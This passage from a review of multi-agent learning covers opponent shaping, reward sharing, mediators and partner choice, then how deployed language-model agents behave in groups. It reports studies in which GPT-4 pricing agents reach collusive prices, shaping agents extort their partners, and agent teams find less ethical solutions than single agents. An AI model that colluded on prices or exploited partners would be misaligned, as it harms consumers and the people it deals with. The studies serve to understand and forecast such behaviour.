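| Method | Cooperation in the Stag Hunt | Cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
| Both | 42% | 37% |

The peer-learning correction accounts for all the gain in the Stag Hunt and most of it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the difference between 32 and 37 percent is within the margin of error. Even with both corrections, the agents failed to cooperate in more than half of the runs of each game.

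To prove that the correction enlarges the region of guaranteed convergence, Shcherbinin and colleagues also assume that it pulls the agents towards the desired equilibrium when they are near it. They found that the correction usually pointed towards cooperation in the Stag Hunt, but it may not in other games. In single-round Chicken, for example, LOLA's shaping term points away from the cooperative outcome, as shown below.

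Little of the effect remained with neural-network policies. In a cooking game, the median return over 25 seeds was zero for every method. Agents with only the peer-learning correction had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for independent learners, but their average would be about 0.1 without a single run that scored 117. In a neural-network version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all the methods ended in defection.

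### Why shaping should fade out

Unlike the own-learning correction, the peer-learning correction does not vanish at an equilibrium. It can therefore help agents choose between equilibria, but agents that keep using it may converge away from the equilibrium, as the two firms did at 4.14 instead of 4. Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that when the shaping is weak, this displacement is roughly proportional to its strength.

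They therefore use shaping early in training and then fade it out. Once the agents are inside the desired equilibrium's ordinary basin of attraction, plain policy gradient can bring them to the equilibrium. Fading made no measurable difference in their Stag Hunt, where cooperation reached 42.5 percent with fading and 41.25 percent without, so the argument for it rests on the theory.

The timing matters because the agents must be inside the original basin when shaping stops, not only the enlarged one. In the LOLA example with η = 0.05, a pair at p + q = 1.4 is on its way to mutual Stag. If shaping stops then, the boundary returns to 1.5 and the pair goes to mutual Hare. Nobody can see this boundary in a large neural network. When Shcherbinin and colleagues switched shaping off at a fixed time in the cooking game, none of the 25 runs learned the task.

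### Shaping without seeing inside the other agent

Most of the methods described so far require information that a deployed agent would not have, such as the other agent's parameters or rewards. Lee and colleagues instead trained a neural network to serve as the learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, the network takes as input the agent's own payoff table and the moves and rewards the agent observed, and adjusts the agent's policy. They trained it in simulated lifetimes of 100 matches against copies of itself, independent learners and fixed strategies. Once deployed, it never receives another agent's policy, parameters or rewards.

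In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule's behavior depended on its partner. Against an independent learner, both sides cooperated in about half of the rounds at first, but by the end the independent learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and the shaper in 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed each lifetime with the shaper using its final policy from the first match onwards, the independent learner cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds. Its cooperation therefore depended on how the shaper's policy changed over time, not only on the final policy. Two copies of the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8 percent of the final rounds.

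This has not yet worked in a larger environment. In the Coin Game, Lee and colleagues had to use a simpler form of the rule, and it learned to behave like ordinary policy gradient, with no shaping.

Language models can shape other learners through the text in their prompts. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One was an independent learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, and its prompt included a running count of how often each combination of actions had occurred. After training, the shaper earned 3.96 per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while the independent learner earned 0.10. An ordinary learner that saw a similar summary did not achieve the same effect, so the prompt alone does not explain the result.

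Other agents adapt in context, without changing their weights. Lee and colleagues group in-context co-player inference, a 2026 method, with SHAPER. These agents use a recurrent or sequence model that acts on its own history, so they hold what they have learned about a partner in the network's activations rather than in a separate update rule. Comparing their weights before and after an encounter would not show how they adapted to that partner.

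### Shaping does not always lead to cooperation

LOLA is known for producing cooperation among self-interested agents, but its shaping term only leads an agent to influence others for its own benefit. Agents learn to cooperate when their partner can retaliate or is also shaping. Against an independent learner, a shaper often does better through extortion, rewarding cooperation just enough to sustain it and keeping most of the gains.

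Extortion does not always leave the victim worse off than it would be without shaping. Foerster and colleagues' independent learners earned −1.54 against LOLA, compared with −1.99 against each other. Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner, however, earned only 0.10 per round, when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper had cooperated often enough to teach it to cooperate, and had then gradually stopped. The final test used frozen policies, so it does not show how long the learner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

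Two shapers can also do badly against each other. In single-round Chicken, LOLA's shaping term is −η(8 − 4p), where p is the probability of swerving, so it always pushes an agent towards driving straight. If η is above 1/4, this push outweighs the rest of the agent's update. A shaper then gets 4 against an independent learner, which learns to swerve, but two shapers both learn to drive straight, so they crash every time and get 0.

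Lee and colleagues saw the same problem in a tournament of repeated Chicken. SHAPER and M-FOS, which had trained only against independent learners, drove straight. Lee and colleagues' discovered rule did not yield to them, so the two sides mostly crashed. SHAPER and M-FOS also had the two lowest scores in self-play, while the discovered rule, which spent 40 percent of its training with copies of itself, had the highest. A shaper's training partners thus strongly affect whether it cooperates with other shapers.

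Shaping has worked much better when the agents' interests coincide. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' Stag Hunt, 90 percent of the pairs without a shaper ended at mutual Hare, and the average payoff was 1.30. With one shaper, every pair reached mutual Stag and earned about 3.96 each. The shaper's own reward favoured the outcome that was best for both.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers had to change the shaper's reward to get cooperation. When they made mutual cooperation the shaper's most valuable outcome, every pair cooperated. Rewarding the shaper for the two agents' total payoff, which seemed an equally natural choice, made it cooperate while its partner defected.

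Someone therefore has to choose the shaper's target. Shcherbinin and colleagues take the target as given and acknowledge that payoff dominance, total welfare, fairness and robustness can conflict. In the unequal game of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, the second player gets a payoff of 1 if the first player shapes towards the largest total, and 2 if the first player shapes towards equality.

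## Changing rewards, partners and starting points

Opponent shaping requires an agent's own learning rule to anticipate how the other agents learn. A designer can take a simpler approach and alter the rewards, the agent's initial policy, how it treats its early experience, or the partners it meets, without changing the other agents' learning rules.

### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

Suppose each agent in the Stag Hunt adds its partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight w, to its own. If the partner hunts Stag with probability q, the agent's two actions are worth

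$$\text{Stag: } 4q(1+w) + 3w(1-q), \qquad \text{Hare: } 3 + 3w(1-q).$$

The terms with 3w(1 − q) cancel, because a partner that hunts Hare gets 3 whatever the agent does. Stag is therefore the better choice when

$$q > \frac{3}{4(1+w)}.$$

This threshold falls from 0.75 at w = 0 to 0.5 at w = 0.5 and 0.375 at w = 1. Under the plain gradient, the Stag basin grows from 12.5 percent of starting points to 50 percent and then 72 percent. If one agent has w = 1 and the other remains selfish, the basin covers about 45 percent.

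Peysakhovich and Lerer proved in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that such weights enlarge the Stag basin in every game of this type. They also state that a high enough weight in either agent makes mutual Stag the only stable outcome. That part of the theorem requires Hare to have a higher payoff against a Stag hunter than against another Hare hunter. Here the payoff is 3 in both cases, so mutual Hare remains an equilibrium at every finite w.

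In their simulations, one prosocial agent was enough to make good outcomes more common in the payoff-table game and three grid games. In the grid games, being prosocial also increased that agent's own reward, so a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward might still make it prosocial.

Designers have no such reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gets 2 less than if it defected, and its partner gets 3 more, so cooperating is worthwhile only if the agent's weight w exceeds 2/3. The agents cooperate if both have such a weight, but if only one does, its selfish partner defects and gets 5 while the prosocial agent gets 0.

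### How much reward agents have to share

Agents can also agree to exchange part of their actual rewards. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. A game's self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. It is 0.6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, because after sharing, an agent gets 3 from mutual cooperation and 5s from defecting against a cooperator.

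For long games, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents in three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests. They trained the agents without sharing, then lowered s step by step to find the largest value at which the group's performance was close to its best.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which never grow back in a patch they have stripped bare. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward, and the rest is split equally among the others. When s fell from 0.33 to 0.29, the group's average reward jumped from 295 to 540, so the threshold lies between those two values. At 0.29, an agent values another agent's apple 40 percent as much as its own.

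In Clean Up, seven agents have to clean a river for apples to grow, and the level lies between 0.25 and 0.29. This estimate is less certain because it rests on five seeds and a lenient significance threshold of 0.1. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, it would be one step higher.

The levels also depend on where training starts. Willis and colleagues deliberately began with selfish groups, which are hard to shift toward cooperation. When they began with agents that had only played alone, slightly less sharing was enough to produce cooperation, though more slowly.

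The third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by the paper's definition. Green mushrooms reward the whole group, red ones reward only the eater, and eating either kind makes more of it grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Sharing rewards did not help agents learn to do this, but changing the path of training did. Agents that trained in the full group of five from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents that began alone and gained partners one at a time learned to eat green ones.

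### Insurance for hunting alone

A third party, or mediator, can instead pay c to an agent that hunts Stag while its partner hunts Hare. Stag is then worth 4q + c(1 − q), and the threshold becomes (3 − c)/(4 − c). The threshold is 0.5 at c = 2 and falls to 0 at c = 3. Once both agents hunt Stag, the mediator pays nothing.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a general method that assumes only that the agents' average regret goes to zero. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, an agent that plays its part in the target equilibrium receives a small bonus α if everyone else does too, and a bonus of 1 + α if anyone does not. Playing its part is then strictly better for each agent, whatever the others do.

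With a suitable α, the average payment and the average distance from the target both shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/4) over T rounds. At that rate, cutting them to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

The total payment still grows without limit, and Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough for all learners of this kind. Low regret is a weak assumption because it allows the agents to return to mutual Hare as soon as the offer ends. Mutual Hare is also an equilibrium, so playing it adds no regret. Policy-gradient learners are easier to steer because they stay at Stag once they are inside its basin.

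The mediator must also know the game's payoffs and a bound on the agents' regret. In games with several steps, it may see only the moves that agents made, not what they would have done in parts of the game they didn't reach. In that case, no fixed cap on individual payments works for every game, although modest caps were enough in most of the experiments.

Later methods need less information in advance. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for learning a payment strategy without prior knowledge of the agents' learning rules. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) covers large populations in games whose rewards the mediator does not know at first, so the mediator also has to pay agents to explore.

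### When the payments stop

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, tested directly whether cooperation outlasts the intervention. Their planning agent hands out rewards and punishments to two policy-gradient learners. It chooses them by predicting each learner's next step, much as LOLA does, but it aims for the highest total payoff. After 4,000 episodes they switched it off and let the learners continue for another 4,000. These are the average probabilities of mutual cooperation over ten runs:

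| Game | Without the planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation lasted without the planner only in the Stag Hunt, the only game where it is an equilibrium. There, the planner had moved the pair of agents into a basin of attraction that already existed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such basin, so the planner has to stay, although it eventually rarely has to intervene. It began by rewarding cooperation and later switched to punishing defection, which by then was rare. Results in Chicken varied widely between runs, and some pairs may still have been changing when the experiment ended.

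Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move rewards from one player to the other. In the Stag Hunt, average cooperation fell to 69.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Those figures are consistent with seven runs near 99 percent and three near zero, so probably no run was close to the average. A Stag Hunt planner most needs to make mutual Hare worse for both agents at once, and redistribution cannot do that.

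### Optimism early in learning

Changing how learning begins may be enough to reach an outcome that can sustain itself. One method is optimistic initialisation, the very high starting estimates that Calvano and colleagues tried with their sellers. Suppose two agents in the Stag Hunt rate both actions at 5, always take the one they rate higher, and learn at a rate of 0.1. They alternate between Stag and Hare until their estimate for Hare falls below 4. After that they always choose Stag, because mutual Stag gives each of them a reward of 4.

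This works only because the agents switch at nearly the same time. If the second agent has a learning rate of 0.2 and both try Stag first, they soon start switching at different times. By the fourteenth round, the second agent has chosen Stag alone twice, and its value estimate for Stag is 2.8. It chooses Hare from then on, and its partner eventually does the same.

Lenient learners ignore low payoffs caused by a partner's early mistakes. One version collects κ payoffs for an action and learns only from the highest. For Stag, the highest is 4 unless the partner hunted Hare every time. If the partner hunts Stag with probability q, Stag therefore looks better than Hare when 4[1 − (1 − q)^κ] is above 3.

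Hysteretic learners use a normal learning rate when an outcome is better than expected and a lower one when it is worse. (This is different from the hysteresis described earlier.) If the lower rate is a fraction f of the normal one, the estimate for Stag settles around 4q/(q + f(1 − q)), which exceeds 3 when q is above 3f/(1 + 3f).

| How the agent learns | Stag looks better if the partner hunts it more than |
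|---|---|
| From every payoff equally | 75% of the time |
| From the best of 2 payoffs | 50% |
| From the best of 5 payoffs | 24% |
| From disappointments at a third of the normal rate | 50% |
| From disappointments at a tenth of the normal rate | 23% |

Neither method changes the game or requires access to the partner's rewards, but both produce biased estimates. An agent that hunts Stag with a partner who does so half the time earns 2 on average, when Hare would have earned it 3. Optimistic learners also overrate actions whose high rewards come from chance rather than coordination. An action that yields 6 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing is worth 1.5, but a learner that keeps the best of five rewards rates it at about 4.6, above mutual Stag. Designers therefore usually reduce the leniency as training proceeds.

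### Assuming that the others will do their part

*Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) takes optimism further. Each agent evaluates its actions as if the others would respond with whatever is best for that agent. In the Stag Hunt, it therefore values Stag at 4 and Hare at 3 from every starting point.

The assumption is justified in "no-conflict" games, where the same joint policies are best for everyone. The method found a best equilibrium in all 21 two-by-two games of this type. It was also the only tested method to solve all three larger tasks, in which agents receive a penalty for attempting a joint task alone. In Boulder Push, one of these tasks, the method's returns were negative for the first half of training because the agents kept trying to cooperate despite the penalties.

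In Chicken, the same reasoning would make both agents crash. Each would assume that the other swerves, rate driving straight at 4 and swerving at 3, and so drive straight.

Optimism can fail even without a conflict. Friends Q-learning, an older method, makes the same assumption but has no way to choose between equally good equilibria. In a game with two equilibria that each give a reward of 10, its agents sometimes aimed for different ones and received −100. Pareto Actor-Critic avoided this, but it needs a shared simulator for training, and the number of joint actions it must evaluate grows exponentially with the number of agents.

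### Training on the wrong rewards first

Another way to find a good starting policy is to train in a different game. In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) train separate pairs of agents on randomly altered rewards, test all the pairs in the original game, and continue training the best pair there. Yasir and colleagues did something similar by hand when they temporarily removed the reward for foraging.

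The advantage of randomizing rewards is greatest when an agent that hunts Stag alone loses a lot. Suppose two Stag hunters get 4 each, two Hare hunters get 1 each, and a Hare hunter paired with a Stag hunter gets 3 while the Stag hunter loses 100. Under the plain gradient, only about one random start in 5,200 leads to Stag. Tang and colleagues prove that, however large the loss, the probability that at least one of N random reward tables produces the Stag policies is at least 1 − 0.6^N, so ten tables are enough for a 99 percent chance.

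They also tested the method in a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, where players grow by eating smaller cells and can eat each other. With no penalty for losing mass, the selected and retrained agents averaged a score of 8.9. Training the same number of pairs on the original rewards gave 3.3, and a bonus for exploring new states gave 3.2. The best starting pair came from a version with no reward for eating the partner.

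The altered rewards are gone by the end of training, so nobody has to keep supplying them to maintain the result. But the developer must control all the agents during training and decide which of the discovered outcomes is best. Tang and colleagues could avoid that decision because every equilibrium they found gave both players equal rewards.

### Leaving a bad partner

A better starting point does not help in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation has no basin of attraction there. Partner choice can help, because it turns separate rounds into ongoing relationships that an agent can lose.

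Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Defection at First Sight*, simulated 20 Q-learners that played 20 rounds per episode with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round, either partner could leave. Unattached agents were then randomly matched with new partners they knew nothing about. When matching was always random, the agents learned to defect. When agents could leave, about 75 percent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation after five million episodes.

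Within 100 episodes, the agents had learned to defect against every new partner. Leaving a partner now meant facing a defection from the next one, so staying became more attractive. Over the next 100,000 episodes, most agents learned to leave partners that defected again after the first round. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation took over from the second round onwards only after agents had learned this.

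Opening with defection makes a new partnership less rewarding at first, but this loss alone is too small to deter cheating. An agent gains 2 by defecting against an established partner. If the partner leaves, the agent spends the next round in mutual defection with a stranger and earns 1 instead of 3, which exactly cancels the gain. The remaining deterrent is that cooperators stay together, so an agent that loses its partner is likely to meet a persistent defector.

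A higher fee did not help. When the agents could also learn a separate policy for the second round, most defected in both of the first two rounds, and cooperation reached only about 60 percent. Russell and colleagues attribute this to frequent switching and to the larger number of strategies, making it harder to learn which partnerships were worth keeping.

Earlier models gave agents more information. In a 2024 study by Leung and Turrini, agents knew a new partner's last move and could respond to it at once. The same year, Ren and Zeng placed agents on a grid where each chose which of its four neighbours to play with, based on its memory of their behaviour (*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The agents learned to prefer cooperative neighbours, and cooperators formed clusters.

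Ren and Zeng's result does not isolate the effect of partner choice, however, because their agents also compared their own payoffs with the population's average payoff for the other action. Russell and colleagues' agents relied only on their own rewards and their current partner's last move. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that being free to leave a partner can sustain cooperation among independent learners, at least when the population is large enough to provide another partner.

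## Predicting how deployed AI agents will interact

Most of the learners described so far are small programs that researchers trained together in a simulator. Deployed AI agents are usually large language models that companies trained separately, and they meet while booking appointments, setting prices or editing shared files. Whether the results on learning apply to them depends on an argument in three steps:

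1. Deployed agents adapt to one another.
2. The situations in which they meet have several stable outcomes, or none.
3. Tests of a single agent therefore do not settle what a group will do.

The first step needs justifying, because most deployed models do not update their weights while in use. The third step is too strong as stated, because researchers have forecast the behaviour of whole groups from answers that agents gave individually.

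### Adapting without updating weights

Retraining is the slowest way for deployed agents to adapt. A developer may train a new version partly on records of how the old version performed with other companies' agents. This resembles the learning rules described earlier, but each update takes weeks or months, and the developer changes many other things at the same time.

Memory works much faster. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on a network and repeatedly had two neighbours each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The weights never changed, but each prompt listed the agent's last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Over 432 runs, fictitious play (responding to partners' past choices) described the agents better than a rule that favours whatever has paid best.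 A model with fixed weights can therefore behave like a learner. (Fictitious play normally settles in matching games, so the fit does not show whether language models would cycle in other games.)

Memory length also affected the groups' final state. In well-connected networks, neighbours ended up matching 99.6 percent of the time when agents remembered 2 interactions and 85.2 percent when they remembered 10, because agents with longer memories held on to outdated evidence and more letters stayed in use.

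Agents can copy each other without retraining or memory. If an agent can see what others have chosen or written, it can copy that, and its own output becomes part of what the next agent sees. The shared environment then preserves the history even if no agent remembers it.

### The same group with two outcomes

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. In their experiment, each of 50 copies of a model supported one of two opinions. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it all the others' opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own previous opinions. The experiment covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from political positions to cats versus dogs.

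One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly divided groups of Gemma 3 27B agents consistently moved to self-identification. When only 30 percent of agents supported it at the start, some runs ended with almost everyone on one side and some with almost everyone on the other. When 10 percent did, virtually every run ended at biological sex classification. For other combinations of model and opinion pair, the outcome did not depend on the starting split. Gemma groups always came to prefer renewable energy to fossil fuels, and groups of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, always reached the same side of the gender pair.

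The researchers then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. For the first pair, 35 stubborn agents moved a Gemma group to the second opinion, and the group kept that opinion after they left. When the researchers gradually varied the number of stubborn agents and the side they took, they found hysteresis. With the same stubborn agents present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side earlier stubborn agents had supported.

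### Forecasting the group from one agent's answers

To explain these results, the researchers measured how a single agent responds to groups with different majorities. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that the agent picks the first opinion closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(\beta(m+h))\big],$$

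where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The parameter β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its bias towards the first opinion. This is the softmax rule from the section on exploration, with 1/(2β) as the temperature.

On average, support stops changing when this probability equals the current share of supporters, which gives

$$m = \tanh(\beta(m+h)).$$

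For β = 2 and h = 0.1, the next agent responds as follows:

| Current support for the first opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it | Support then tends to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | fall |
| 30% | 23% | fall |
| 40% | 40% | stay, but only just |
| 50% | 60% | rise |
| 70% | 88% | rise |

The equation has three solutions, at 3.5, 40 and 99 percent support. A group that starts below about 40 percent ends near the lowest solution, and one that starts above it ends near the highest. An evaluator who showed one agent an evenly divided group would see only a mild preference, 60 percent to 40, and would have no reason to expect either extreme.

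If h rises above about 0.27, the two lower solutions merge and disappear, and every group ends near 99 percent. If β is 1 or less, there is only one outcome, whatever the bias.

A run of unlikely answers can carry a finite group across the boundary and out of the lower outcome. For 50 agents with these values, this takes about 56,000 updates per agent on average. Stubborn agents can shift a group much faster. By the paper's formula, 15 stubborn supporters of the second opinion are enough to tip a group of 50 out of the 99 percent outcome, and 6 stubborn supporters of the first can tip it back.

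De Marzo and colleagues tested the forecast on 20 opinion pairs per model, starting each group with 95 percent of agents on the side the model disfavoured. The groups largely stayed on that side when the formula predicted two possible outcomes and moved to the favoured side when it predicted one. Two outcomes were possible for more than 60 percent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30 percent with GPT-5 mini.

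The third step of the argument therefore needs amending. Testing an agent against a range of possible groups can establish what a group will do, at least when every agent sees the same simple information, but testing it in isolation does not.

The study calls a group "misaligned" if it ends on the opposite side from the one it reaches after an even start. That outcome can be harmless, such as preferring dogs to cats, so the percentages do not measure harm. The values of β and h depend on the prompt. Across five wordings, the S-shape held, but the values shifted enough that a pair could have two outcomes under one wording and only one under another.

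### Biases that appear only after a few encounters

Agents with memory can be harder to test, because their choices depend on their history. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the same letter-matching payoffs, but let any two of 24 agents meet and had each remember its last five encounters. With three of the four models tested, the groups agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also agreed on one.

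Some letters won more often than others, unlike in the matching game described earlier, where the options were interchangeable and each won equally often. When the only letters were Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 70B with an empty memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but groups of these agents were biased towards M.

Researchers may be able to predict such a collective bias by testing isolated agents with a history of past plays, although Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. In their data, an agent that had first played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 percent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Each agent already had this asymmetry, but only a test that supplied a history could reveal it.

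Stubborn agents could also overturn one convention more easily than the other. They had to make up between 2 and 67 percent of the population, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1 70B, groups that started by agreeing on the weaker letter abandoned it without any stubborn agents, so that convention was not stable.

### Copying on a public wiki

In these experiments, the researchers chose what the agents could see. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses agents that met on a public wiki in June 2026 and left notes to help one another with timed questions. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. The main analysis covers 1,201 usernames, each roughly corresponding to one agent.

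The agents copied in proportion to what was in view. A page that made up a fifth of the last 100 edits had about a one-in-five chance of being an agent's next choice. If two in ten recent usernames contained the word "Scout", so did about two in ten new ones. For wording, the researchers studied 17 cases with two competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. If a share ρ of the uses already on the page had form A, the next agent wrote A with probability

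$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho.$$

Here μ_A is the probability that an agent writes form A when the page contains only B, and μ_B is the probability that it writes B when the page contains only A. Their sum averages 0.09 for terms that agents coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capitalization.

This response is a straight line instead of an S-curve, so it has no tipping point. In the long run, the share of form A approaches μ_A/(μ_A + μ_B) wherever it starts. But when μ_A and μ_B are small, the process is close to the urn that gains a ball of whichever colour is drawn, and the effect of early events fades very slowly. If a page grows from 3 uses to 300, on average 66 percent of the initial imbalance remains when μ_A + μ_B is 0.09, and 28 percent when it is 0.28. Since agents typically wrote on a page for only about an hour, the first writer's influence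 could easily last as long as the page was active.

A group's history can therefore matter throughout the period people care about, even if only one outcome is stable. This makes the second step of the argument less necessary.

The wiki record is weaker evidence of copying than a laboratory experiment. It shows what each agent could see but not what it read, and agents on the same page often had the same task, which could make their notes similar without any copying. Still, when the majority form on the page differed from the majority form in recent uses across the wiki, agents used the page's form in 72 percent of 348 cases.

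### Prices that depend on a sentence

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning sellers. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of market history and its own notes from the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, far sooner than the Q-learners had.

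The researchers compared two versions of the instructions in 21 runs each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly level. Agents given the first version also answered correctly when asked whether lower prices sell more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. High prices also appeared in later tests with GPT-5.2 and with two sellers that used different kinds of agents.

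In an earlier test, each model set prices alone as a monopolist, and GPT-4 did best. The test showed that GPT-4 could find a profitable price, but not how it would behave when it had a rival.

Fish and colleagues also reset finished runs to an early period, replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again. The agent chose a substantially higher price. This shows that an early note affects behaviour, but path dependence would require the effect to last until the end of the run.

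The agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, so the prediction that a cut would start a price war had some basis. In a self-confirming equilibrium, such a prediction could keep prices high without ever being tested.

### When each agent's choice looks sensible

Knowing how often each agent makes each choice may not be enough to predict the group's result. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) studied agents that each had to submit a job to one of two servers before a deadline. In one test, nine jobs remained, and the larger server could process six and the smaller one two. All nine agents saw accurate evidence that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew recovery was possible, every agent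 chose the larger server, so six jobs finished and the smaller server was left idle.

Each agent had used the evidence correctly, but the result was not an equilibrium. An agent that switched to the smaller server would have been certain to succeed, instead of having a two-thirds chance. But identical models with identical information tend to make the same choice, so none of them switched.

Suppose every agent chooses the larger server seven times out of nine. The number of jobs that finish still depends on how the nine choices are related:

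| How the nine agents choose | Average number of jobs finished |
|---|---|
| All make the same choice | 5.1 |
| Each chooses independently | 7.4 |
| Exactly seven choose the larger server | 8 |

A test that records one agent's choices cannot distinguish these cases. Ezaki and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave agents numbers without explaining how to use them. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups finished more jobs when their members had different numbers than when they all had the same number, although the overall frequency of each choice barely changed.

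Shared information could also make groups swing back and forth. When both servers worked normally and agents saw how many requests each server had received, all 16 GPT-6 Luna agents first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still unserved then all went back to the larger one. This resembles the behavior of the drivers on two congested roads, but the jobs finished too soon to show whether the swings would have lasted.

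Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied more realistic work. They compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could exchange messages. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios in four settings. These are the results for two Claude models in three of them:

| Setting | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
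|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients | Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

Results for the first two settings are percentages of the best achievable value. The result for the third is how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked the displaced patient, when the relevant facts arrived over several calls. In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

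The same models did better when one agent handled all the requests, so lack of skill does not explain the teams' results. Scattered information explains part of the gap in the clinic. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap was much smaller for three of the five models. In the computing-budget setting, participation was also lower in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents took some action in teams of four and 10 percent did in teams of sixteen, though the larger teams faced different scenarios.

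Teams of AI agents can differ from single agents in how ethically they act as well as in how effective they are. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 tasks. According to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, teams in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software firm found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did.

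These comparisons support the argument's conclusion in a different way. They don't test whether a group has several stable outcomes, but a group can do worse than its members' individual abilities suggest even if it has only one.

### What a forecast would need

A forecast has to be based on many runs from varied starting points. If De Marzo and colleagues had started every Gemma group evenly divided, they would have seen only one outcome for their first pair of opinions. For deployed agents, the starting point includes their notes, the messages already in the shared workspace and the order in which they arrive. Each starting point also has to be run repeatedly, because a single run is weak evidence about what a team usually does. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes of the group-order task unchanged, 45.5 percent succeeded.

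Response curves make it easier to find the outcomes a group can reach. An evaluator can show one agent made-up groups with 0, 10, 20 percent support for an option, and so on, and plot how often the agent picks that option. A group can stay at any level of support that equals the agent's probability of picking the option. The outcome is stable if the curve passes from above the current share to below it as support increases. But the measurements have to be precise. With 100 answers, a measured probability of 40 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. In the worked example, an error of that size at the boundary would also shift the boundary's estimated position by about 10 points. Fitting a curve to answers at many different shares reduces the error.

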